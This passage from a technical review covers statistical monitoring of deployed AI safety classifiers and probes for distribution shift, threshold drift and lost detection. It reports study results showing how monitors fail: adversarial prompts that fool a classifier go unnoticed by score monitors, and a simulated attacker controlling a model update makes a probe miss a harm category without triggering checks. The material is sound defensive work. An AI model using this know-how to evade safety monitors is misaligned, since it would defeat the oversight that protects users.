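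The team can bet on unusually high scores with the payoff κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. This payoff averages 1 over evenly spread p-values. With κ = 0.3, a score in the top 1% multiplies the wealth by at least 7.5, while a score in the middle cuts it by about half. The wealth grows only if high scores keep arriving more often than they should. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* presents this as a way to detect distribution shift online, and *WATCH* (2025) develops it for monitoring AI deployments.

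A warning from such a test shows only that evidence of change has accumulated. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the test responds to any departure from independent, identically distributed data, even a benign one, and that it depends heavily on which score the team ranks. For a similar reason, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for these tests, treats whether to retrain or recalibrate as a separate decision.

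If every new score is added to the record, shifted scores gradually fill it and stop looking unusual. A frozen record avoids this, but if its 200 prompts happened to score low, ordinary traffic will keep looking high and the wealth can grow even if nothing has changed.

### A large test of score monitoring

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested KS monitoring on four safety classifiers. Two were small models based on DeBERTa, and the others were Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other sources: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, long texts with harmful passages, published jailbreaks, and requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimised to fool a classifier.

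The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. He didn't use the textbook critical value because overlapping windows and repeated tests make it wrong.

Twenty random repeats of each combination gave 800 tests. In 694 of them (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. The average delay was 39.7 prompts for windows of 100 and 45.6 for windows of 200. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 tests failed because of false alarms. In 68 of these, the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the unchanged stream set one off, with seven tests failing both ways.

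The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. Some of that spread may come from setting each alarm threshold on only 50 streams. One of those streams contained the same prompts as the unchanged test stream, so the rates aren't an independent check.

The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. For DeBERTa, it was 28 prompts with paraphrases and 37 with adversarial suffixes. For Llama Guard, it was 70 with paraphrases and 28 with adversarial suffixes. The longest delay was 94 prompts, for Llama Guard with Singlish.

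These results measure how quickly scores changed and are only weak evidence of lost accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed and set off the alarm. One of the sources also didn't test what it was named for, because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 long texts.

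In a smaller experiment, Leong streamed 22 adversarial prompts through the monitor, all of which DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the attacks scored about 0.01, like the harmless prompts before them, so the KS test had almost no difference to detect. Llama Guard gave the same prompts high scores, and the monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs using those scores. A score monitor can therefore miss attacks that fool its classifier, unless the team also monitors a second classifier that the attacker didn't target.

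Attacks also rarely replace all the traffic at once. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, the KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when the new source made up at least 20% of traffic. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, which adds up small excesses over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts. Its reliability is unclear, because its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic rose to 100% in one run but hardly changed in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

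Harmless traffic can cause alarms too. Leong built a set of 3,768 harmless prompts that included ordinary chat, creative writing, code and longer conversations. On this mixture, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The test covered only DeBERTa, but any team that calibrates its drift detector on a single clean dataset risks the same result, because the detector's threshold needs representative data as much as the monitor's does.

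Betting tests did not outperform KS in these experiments. An earlier version of the study found them better at detecting weak changes, but it gave the betting test 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When both had the same 500, KS was faster in eight of twelve combinations, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts against 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test's guarantee requires the true average score, but the test used an estimate. In simulated streams of 500 prompts, this raised the false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%, so a betting test on a short record has a weaker guarantee than its formula gives.

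### Checking the false-positive rate after a model update

When the assistant's model changes, the team can test its threshold more directly, without new labels. It can run its stored harmless prompts through the new model and compare their scores with the threshold.

Shire and Kim do this with an estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the estimated change in the FPR at threshold τ is

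G = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)]

They average G over five versions of each probe and warn if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier invented example, where the mean rose by 0.5 and the standard deviation rose to 1.3, G is about 8.

Unlike the two-moment model, this check takes its means and standard deviations from the calibration prompts and predicts the FPR on other prompts. Shire and Kim compared it with four alternatives on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and probe layer from the first phase of their study. They counted a combination as damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or halved.

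| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated FPR, from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of alarms on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | above 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flags a fall of at least 0.05 or a value below 0.70, and these updates rarely changed the ranking enough to trigger it. Average thresholded confidence is designed to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data.

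The KS test, by contrast, is too sensitive. With 1,000 stored prompts, a test at the 5% level flags a maximum gap of only 0.06 between the cumulative score distributions. Moving normally distributed scores up by 0.15 standard deviations produces that gap but raises the FPR only from 1% to about 1.5%. A team using KS would investigate nearly half of the updates that had done no serious damage.

The estimated and direct checks performed about equally well, and Shire and Kim give no intervals for the difference. The choice matters more with a shorter record. On 200 harmless prompts with a true FPR of 1%, a direct count has a standard error of about 70% of the rate. The estimate from the mean and standard deviation uses every score, so its standard error is about 36% of the rate, provided the normal curve fits the tail. It would be sensible to calculate both and look more closely when they disagree.

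The estimate also did worse on some updates than it did overall. For the update from Qwen2.5 base to instruct, it flagged only about one in three of the damaged layers. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. All 156 combinations come from seven updates, so they provide less evidence than 156 independent ones would.

Rescoring stored prompts detects only changes caused by a new model. If only the users change, the stored prompts get exactly the same scores as before, and the check never gives a warning. To track the FPR for new users, the team has to label some of their traffic to find harmless prompts.

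The check also does not directly measure the TPR. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-FPR check. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 held-out harmful prompts per category exposed these attacks. Shire and Kim added that test after seeing the attack results, and no attacker tried to evade it, but keeping a small private set of harmful prompts takes little effort.

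### Tracking risk with labels

Once the team has labels from current traffic, it can measure errors or harm instead of inferring them from scores. To do this, Podkopaev and Ramdas assign each case a loss between 0 and 1 and call the average loss the risk. If the cases are harmless prompts and the loss is 1 for a false alarm, the risk is the FPR. If the cases are randomly sampled replies and the loss is 1 for a harmful one, the risk is the rate of harm.

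Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk in the calibration record.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that the team is willing to accept.
3. As labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound L_t on the average risk since launch, using a bound that remains valid however often the team looks.
4. Give a warning when L_t > U + ε.

If the two bounds have error probabilities δ_S and δ_T, the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most δ_S + δ_T. The risk may drift gradually, and labels may arrive late or in batches.

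The tolerance lets the method ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then altered the images. They allowed the error rate to rise by ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause warnings, but slightly moving and distorting them did, even though that change would trouble people least. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored how often a model's set of candidate labels missed the right one. Only the heaviest fog consistently caused a warning.

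A short calibration record limits this method no matter how many labels the team collects after launch. Suppose the team measured two false alarms in 200 harmless prompts. The 97.5% upper bound on the original FPR is then 3.6%, so with a tolerance of one point, the method gives no warning until the lower bound on the new rate exceeds 4.6%. General-purpose bounds can be looser still. For 200 cases, Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance of the losses, adds 9.6 points to the measured rate.

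Averaging the error rate since launch also delays detection. If the error rate is 1% for the first 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 11%, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 6%, even before allowing for sampling error. Change-point methods avoid much of this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies such a method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the risk increases more.

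### Adding a judge's labels

An LLM judge can label far more cases than people can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines human and judge labels by adding prediction-powered inference to the risk-tracking method. The combined method estimates the risk at each step with the PPI++ formula and sets the formula's weight λ from past data only, so the current cases can't influence how much the judge's labels count. If the judge is poor, the estimate is still right on average and the limit on false warnings still holds, but the method takes longer to detect a harmful shift.

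In the main test, the method monitored a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice and similar questions, using one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per step. Harder questions were introduced after step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. The method gave a warning at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The method gave a warning at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for human labels alone. A method that used no true labels never gave a warning.

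The saving in the first test was about 30 human labels out of 530, and it required thousands of judge labels. Better judges helped more, with the average warning coming at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters. All these delays also depend on a generous error allowance, which totals 25% in the standard set-up. A team that wanted at most a 5% chance of a false warning would wait longer.

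Although labels are expensive, the team needs to label some random cases even when the score monitor has raised no alarm. Labelling only after an alarm would miss the attacks that fooled DeBERTa without disturbing its scores, and it would miss a change of policy that alters which prompts count as harmful. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the increase the team wants to catch. If the team knew that 1% of replies had been harmful, a betting test would need roughly 800 labelled replies to detect a rise to 2%, or about two months at 100 labels a week. A rise to 5% would typically show within a week.

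## Re-fitting after a shift

When the fitted threshold no longer works, the easiest repair depends on what data the team has and what has stayed the same since calibration.

| Data the team has | Remedy | What must have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stored harmless prompts | Score them again and re-set the threshold | The mix of harmless prompts |
| Unlabelled traffic | Weight the record to match the new inputs | The relation of input to label |
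| Unlabelled traffic | Correct probabilities for the new share of harm | The inputs within each class |
| A stream of labels | Keep adjusting the threshold | Nothing, but only the long-run average is guaranteed |

### Re-scoring harmless prompts

After a model update, the team's stored scores are out of date, but its stored prompts may still be usable. The team can run them through the new model and reset the threshold without any new labels. Shire and Kim tried this on the nine cases in the first phase of their study, using 1,000 stored prompts for each. The old thresholds had let the false positive rate rise to as much as 15 times its 1% target. With the new thresholds, it averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. Using fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked about as well (0.96 to 1.02 times).

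These figures are averages over many random splits, but a team re-sets its threshold only once. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR falls between 0.5% and 1.6% in nine out of ten draws. A team that needs a firm limit on the FPR should therefore apply the order-statistic rule to the new scores.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the worst case, updating Mistral 7B from base to instruct raised the true positive rate (TPR) from 40% to 79% because the probe flagged far more inputs of every kind. Re-setting the threshold then lowered the TPR to 35%. In most of the other cases, the TPR ended up close to its level before the update or above it.

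Shire and Kim also tried more elaborate repairs, which mostly did worse. One mapped the new model's activations back onto the old model's and kept the old threshold. With the more flexible of two kinds of map, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases. Another re-estimated the mean and spread of each activation, which the probe uses to standardise its inputs. This worked reasonably well on the half-harmful mix used to train the probe, but on live traffic with 1% harmful prompts the FPR was 5 to 24 times the target. Training had set the probe's zero point midway between harmful and harmless activations, and standardising on mostly harmless traffic moved ordinary harmless prompts to that point.

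The simple re-set works only if the stored prompts still represent harmless traffic. Shire and Kim's tests met this condition because the stored and test prompts came from the same datasets. The anonymous paper they describe found that a similar re-set restored the FPR only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. If the team's 200 prompts are tidy instructions and its users write differently, re-scoring those prompts on the new model will repeat the original mistake.

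The team then needs harmless prompts from current users. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated linear probes on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts with a 1% target, the FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts was between 0.4% and 1.2%, or two to six false alarms. With so few false alarms, the rates are imprecise, but there is no sign of the large overshoot they found with Dolly. The probes caught between 19% and 42% of attacks, depending on the chat model. Wherever the prompts come from, the team should check them and control who can change them, because a contaminated set can disable the monitor.

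### Weighting the record to match new inputs

Under covariate shift, the team can sometimes reuse its old record by giving more weight to the kinds of prompt that have become more common. Each recorded prompt x gets an importance weight, the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The estimated FPR at a threshold τ is then the weighted share of harmless prompts that score above it:

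FPR_new ≈ Σ w(xᵢ) × (1 if s(xᵢ) > τ, 0 if not) / Σ w(xᵢ)

Suppose 180 of the team's 200 harmless prompts are short and 20 are long, and long prompts grow to half of the traffic. Each short prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each long one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 20 long prompts now carry half of the total weight, so one false alarm on a long prompt adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated FPR, compared with 0.28 for a short one.

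A common formula for the effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here Σw is 200 and Σw² is about 556, so the 200 prompts give about as much precision as 72 equally weighted ones. The standard error for a 1% rate rises from 0.7 to about 1.2 points. If long prompts grew to 90% of traffic, the effective sample size would be only 25. Weighting isn't worth the trouble if the team can label 72 harmless prompts from current traffic, since those would give about the same precision without weights.

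Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the same weights to extend conformal prediction. The weighted form of the earlier rule for controlling the FPR on average counts every case, including the next one, by its weight. It chooses the lowest threshold for which

(A_w + w_new) / (W + w_new) ≤ α

where A_w is the total weight of the recorded cases above the threshold, W is the total weight of the record, and w_new is the weight of the new case. If the weights are correct and only the mix of inputs has changed, the average FPR stays within α.

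The threshold now depends on the new prompt's weight. For a long prompt, even with no alarms on the record, the left-hand side is 5/205, or 2.4%. No threshold meets a 1% limit, so the monitor would never raise an alarm on a long prompt, even a harmful one. To meet the limit, the team would need at least 495 prompts with the same nine-to-one mix, five times the 99 that the unweighted rule requires.

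Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They aimed for prediction intervals that contained the true noise level 90% of the time, then resampled the test data so that its inputs differed from those in the calibration set. Average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Weighted coverage varied more between calibration sets than coverage did without a shift. Coverage varied about as much when they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only as many cases as the effective sample size.

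The true weights are rarely available. To estimate them, a team can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and use its odds. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x is new, then

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x))

With equal numbers of old and new prompts, a classifier given only a prompt's length assigns a long prompt a 0.83 probability of being new, which gives odds of 5, the same as the true weight. Unequal numbers of old and new prompts multiply every weight by the same constant, which cancels as long as w_new comes from the same classifier. In the wing-noise example, estimated weights gave an average coverage of 91.0%. That test was favourable because it had only five variables and one of the two classifiers had exactly the right form for the shift.

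### When estimated weights collapse

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighted method requires knowing the ratio of two high-dimensional distributions exactly or approximating it well. A prompt's representation inside a safety classifier can have thousands of dimensions, which is enough for a model to separate almost any two small samples.

Leong ran into this problem with three of the four safety classifiers in his study. He estimated weights from their embeddings and limited them to between 0.1 and 10 to keep them stable. The model that compared old and new prompts separated them perfectly, so it gave every recorded prompt almost no chance of appearing in the new traffic, and all 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights don't change the prompts' relative importance, so the correction had practically no effect. The effective sample size was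 300 out of 300, which would normally look like a perfect result.

Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most made the weighting work again. Leong measured coverage as the share of prompts whose set of candidate labels included the right one, with a target of 90%. On published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 for Llama Guard and about 85 for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again.

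This is good evidence of why the weights collapsed, but weaker evidence that the repair works. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the change was not covariate shift alone. Leong also didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always includes the correct one but gives no information about the prompt. He tested the lower dimensions only on the jailbreaks.

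A team can check for the problem by testing its old-versus-new classifier on held-out prompts. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into "old" and "new" groups. For one safety classifier, the old-versus-new classifier labelled 94% of its training prompts correctly, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to guessing. The apparent difference came from fitting too many dimensions to too few prompts. If the held-out AUROC is close to 1, the two groups really differ, and the old record is of little use however the team weights it.

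Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid estimating weights in high dimensions when a single simple variable drives the change. If the new traffic differs from the old only in its share of long prompts, the weight depends on length alone. The team can then find the weights for long and short prompts by counting each kind in the old and new traffic. The same approach works for language or type of customer, but it fails if the prompts within a group also change, for example if the old long prompts were essays and the new ones are computer code.

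### Correcting for a new share of harm

Under label shift, a threshold set for a 1% FPR needs no correction, because the FPR depends only on harmless prompts, which all get the same weight.

Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, does change, because it depends on the mix of the two classes. If π is the share of harmful prompts, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Probabilities need correcting for the same reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt is harmful are the odds before seeing the prompt multiplied by the evidence from its score. Label shift changes only the odds before seeing the prompt, so the team can replace the old ones with the new:

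ln[P_new/(1 − P_new)] = ln[P_old/(1 − P_old)] + ln[π_new/(1 − π_new)] − ln[π_old/(1 − π_old)]

Teams often fit a score-to-probability map on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If such a map gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. In traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, the odds before seeing the prompt are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives corrected odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 0.083. A reviewer would therefore find that about one in twelve such prompts is harmful, not nine in ten.

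A threshold based on costs also has to change when the share of harmful prompts changes. In the earlier invented example, a 2% probability of harm corresponded to a score of 1.73 when 1% of prompts were harmful. If that share drops to 0.1%, a 2% probability corresponds to a score of 2.50.

The correction requires an estimate of the new share, which the team can get in several ways. If the TPR and FPR have not changed, the team can use the Rogan–Gladen formula to calculate it from the fraction of traffic that the monitor flags. If the FPR has risen, the estimate will be too high, and nothing in the result will reveal the error.

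Another method uses every probability instead of only the alarms. Shire and Kim credit Saerens and colleagues with adjusting a classifier's outputs to new class shares. The team starts from the old share of harmful prompts, averages the probabilities over the new traffic to get a new estimate, corrects the probabilities for that estimate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate settles. Suppose a map fitted on data that was 50% harmful gives every prompt either 0.9 or 0.1, and 18% of new prompts get 0.9. The first three estimates are 24%, 16% and 13%, and later ones settle at 10%. This method relies on the original probabilities being accurate, and they may not be if the map was fitted on few labels.

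Labelling a random sample avoids both assumptions. With 1,000 labels and a true share of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

Keeping the share of flagged traffic constant after an update requires no labels, but it makes the monitor miss a larger share of attacks when attacks become more common. The extra attacks take up the fixed quota of alarms and push the threshold up. Shire and Kim tested a version of this method that gave the new threshold the same rank among new traffic as the old one had among old traffic. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, the FPR stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. In the invented example, the same change would cut the TPR from 75% to about 34%.

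When conformal predictions use calibration cases from both classes, the team can also weight those cases by label. Each harmful case gets a weight of π_new/π_old, and each harmless case gets (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with studying this version.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

A team with a steady supply of labels can keep correcting its threshold without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that does this with one adjustable number. Applied to false alarms, it works as follows:

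1. Set the threshold so that a share αₜ of recent harmless scores lies above it. If αₜ is negative, raise no alarms.
2. When the next labelled harmless case arrives, record errₜ = 1 if it set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't.
3. Update the share: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where α is the target FPR and γ is the step size.

A false alarm lowers αₜ, which raises the threshold, while each quiet case lowers the threshold slightly. At a 1% target, 99 quiet cases offset one false alarm.

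The method guarantees that over T labelled harmless cases, whatever their distribution, the average FPR differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

This follows from adding up the updates. Over T updates, the total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between the expected and actual numbers of false alarms. αₜ stays in or near the range from 0 to 1, because the monitor raises no alarms when αₜ is below 0, so the next update raises it, and flags everything when αₜ is above 1, so the next update lowers it. The difference therefore stays bounded as T grows.

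Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, using daily intervals that should have contained the true volatility 90% of the time. The coverage of a version with a fixed αₜ sometimes fell well below 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance would produce if the true rate were always 90%. They chose the four stocks they show because the fixed version failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

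Their step size of 0.005 suited a 10% error target, but it is too coarse for a 1% false-alarm target. Each false alarm lowers αₜ by almost 0.005, so three in quick succession take it from 0.01 to about −0.005. The monitor then raises no alarms, even on attacks, until it has seen about 97 harmless cases. Reducing the step size γ to 0.0005 makes this much less likely but weakens the guarantee. To ensure that the average FPR is within one point of its target, the team would need about 19,900 labelled harmless cases with the larger step and 198,000 with the smaller one. At 200 cases a day, collecting them would take about 100 days with the larger step and 2.7 years with the smaller one. These are worst-case figures, and on ordinary data the average usually gets close much sooner.

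*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) likewise notes that small steps adapt slowly and large ones can cause oscillation, and it lists several methods that choose the step automatically. One of them, from Gibbs and Candès's *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to changes in the size of the shift and bounds errors over shorter periods.

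The long-run guarantee covers only the average FPR, so the rate on any particular day can be far from 1%. A monitor that flagged nothing for 99 days and everything on the hundredth would average 1%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that constant steps keep the error rate fluctuating even if the data never change, because every new case moves the threshold.

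Gui and colleagues also prove that some of this instability is unavoidable if the guarantee is too strict. Even with a perfect threshold, the number of false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases typically varies by about 10 around the expected 100. An algorithm that must keep the total closer to 100 than that has to raise the threshold after a chance run of false alarms, even though nothing is wrong. The dividing line is an allowed error in the average that shrinks like 1/√T. If the allowed error shrinks no faster than that, an algorithm can keep the guarantee and still do as well on stable data, in order of magnitude, as ordinary conformal prediction. Their algorithm uses the ordinary threshold and overrides it only when the running total is about to break the limit. The result describes how errors grow over long periods, so it doesn't establish which method is better after a few hundred labels.

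### How much of the past to keep

The simplest way to use a stream of labels is to calculate the FPR from the last k days. A longer window has less sampling error but includes older, less relevant cases. If there are n labelled harmless cases a day, the FPR is near p, and it drifts by d a day, the average case is k/2 days old. The expected squared error is then about

p(1 − p)/(nk) + (dk/2)²

which is smallest when

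k³ = 2p(1 − p)/(nd²)

Suppose a random sample of traffic yields 200 labelled harmless cases a day, and the FPR is about 1% and rising by 0.05 percentage points a day. Then k³ is 396 and the best window is 7.3 days. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Window | Sampling error | Error from drift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 3 days | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
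| 7 days | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 14 days | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 30 days | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The team won't know the drift precisely, because the FPR rises by only 0.35 points over a week and the difference between two weekly estimates has a standard error of 0.38 points. But the best window isn't very sensitive to the drift. It is about 5 days if the drift is twice as fast and 12 days if it is half as fast.

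A week of labels contains 1,400 harmless cases, more than enough for the order-statistic rule at a 1% limit. But the rule assumes a single distribution, so its guarantee is only approximate while the FPR is drifting. After a sudden change, such as a model update, discarding the old scores is better than waiting for them to leave the window.

### Labelling more than the alarms

Teams usually get most of their labels by reviewing alarms, so those labels are biased. If a monitor with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% screens 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, reviewers see 750 harmful prompts and 990 harmless ones. They never see the 250 harmful prompts that the monitor missed.

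These labels are enough to estimate the FPR. Only about 0.3% of the unflagged prompts are harmful, so treating them all as harmless barely changes the estimate. The map from scores to probabilities also stays accurate above the threshold, as long as the score alone decides which prompts people review, but there is no data to fit it below the threshold.

The estimate of the TPR is affected most. Every harmful prompt in the record set off an alarm, so the measured TPR is 100%. Suppose the team in the invented example considers raising its threshold from 2.33 to 3 to reduce reviewing. The true TPR would fall from 75% to 50%, but the team would estimate 67% from the record, because it contains only harmful prompts that scored above 2.33. If the team raises the threshold, later reviews will cover only prompts above 3, so the measured TPR will return to 100% and estimates for any higher threshold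 will again be too high.

A random audit removes the bias. The team reviews each unflagged prompt with a known probability r and counts each harmful one it finds as 1/r missed cases:

estimated harmful prompts = harmful among alarms + (harmful among audited prompts)/r

Auditing 1% of unflagged prompts takes about 980 reviews a day and finds 2.5 missed cases on average, each of which represents 100 missed cases. A single day's estimate is too noisy to use, because the estimated TPR is 88% if the audit finds one missed case and 65% if it finds four. Pooling 30 days of audits reduces the standard error to about two percentage points.

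Missed attacks are more common just below the threshold, so the team could review 5% of the prompts that score between 1.5 and 2.33 and 0.75% of those that score lower. This takes the same number of reviews as a uniform audit but cuts the standard error of the daily number of missed cases from 157 to 111, about as much as doubling the uniform audit would. Every prompt must have some chance of being reviewed, because if the team never reviews the lowest scores, it will miss attacks that fool the monitor completely.

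### When only new labels will do

All the methods that avoid new labels rely on something having stayed the same. If the company rewrites its policy on drug dosages, people have to label cases under the new policy. They can start with the stored prompts instead of collecting new ones.

New labels are also necessary when traffic includes prompts unlike any in the record. Importance weighting can't correct for these prompts because the record has no similar cases to count more heavily, which makes the weight's denominator zero. For example, if an assistant starts accepting Japanese prompts, you can't estimate the FPR on them from an English record.

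Several changes at once create a similar problem, because different combinations can produce the same unlabelled scores. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent paper showing that no map calculated from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every model update. A team can choose the most plausible explanation for the scores but needs labels to check it.

Sometimes a monitor no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and then no threshold will help. In the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, the linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.59 for one family of attacks. It detected none of them with the threshold set for a 1% or 5% FPR. Such a probe needs to be retrained on labelled examples of the attacks it misses and then given a new threshold.

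Nearly every prompt in a random sample is harmless, so collecting harmful examples takes far more labeling than collecting harmless ones. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding the 59 harmful prompts needed to certify a 5% limit on missed attacks takes about 5,900 labels.
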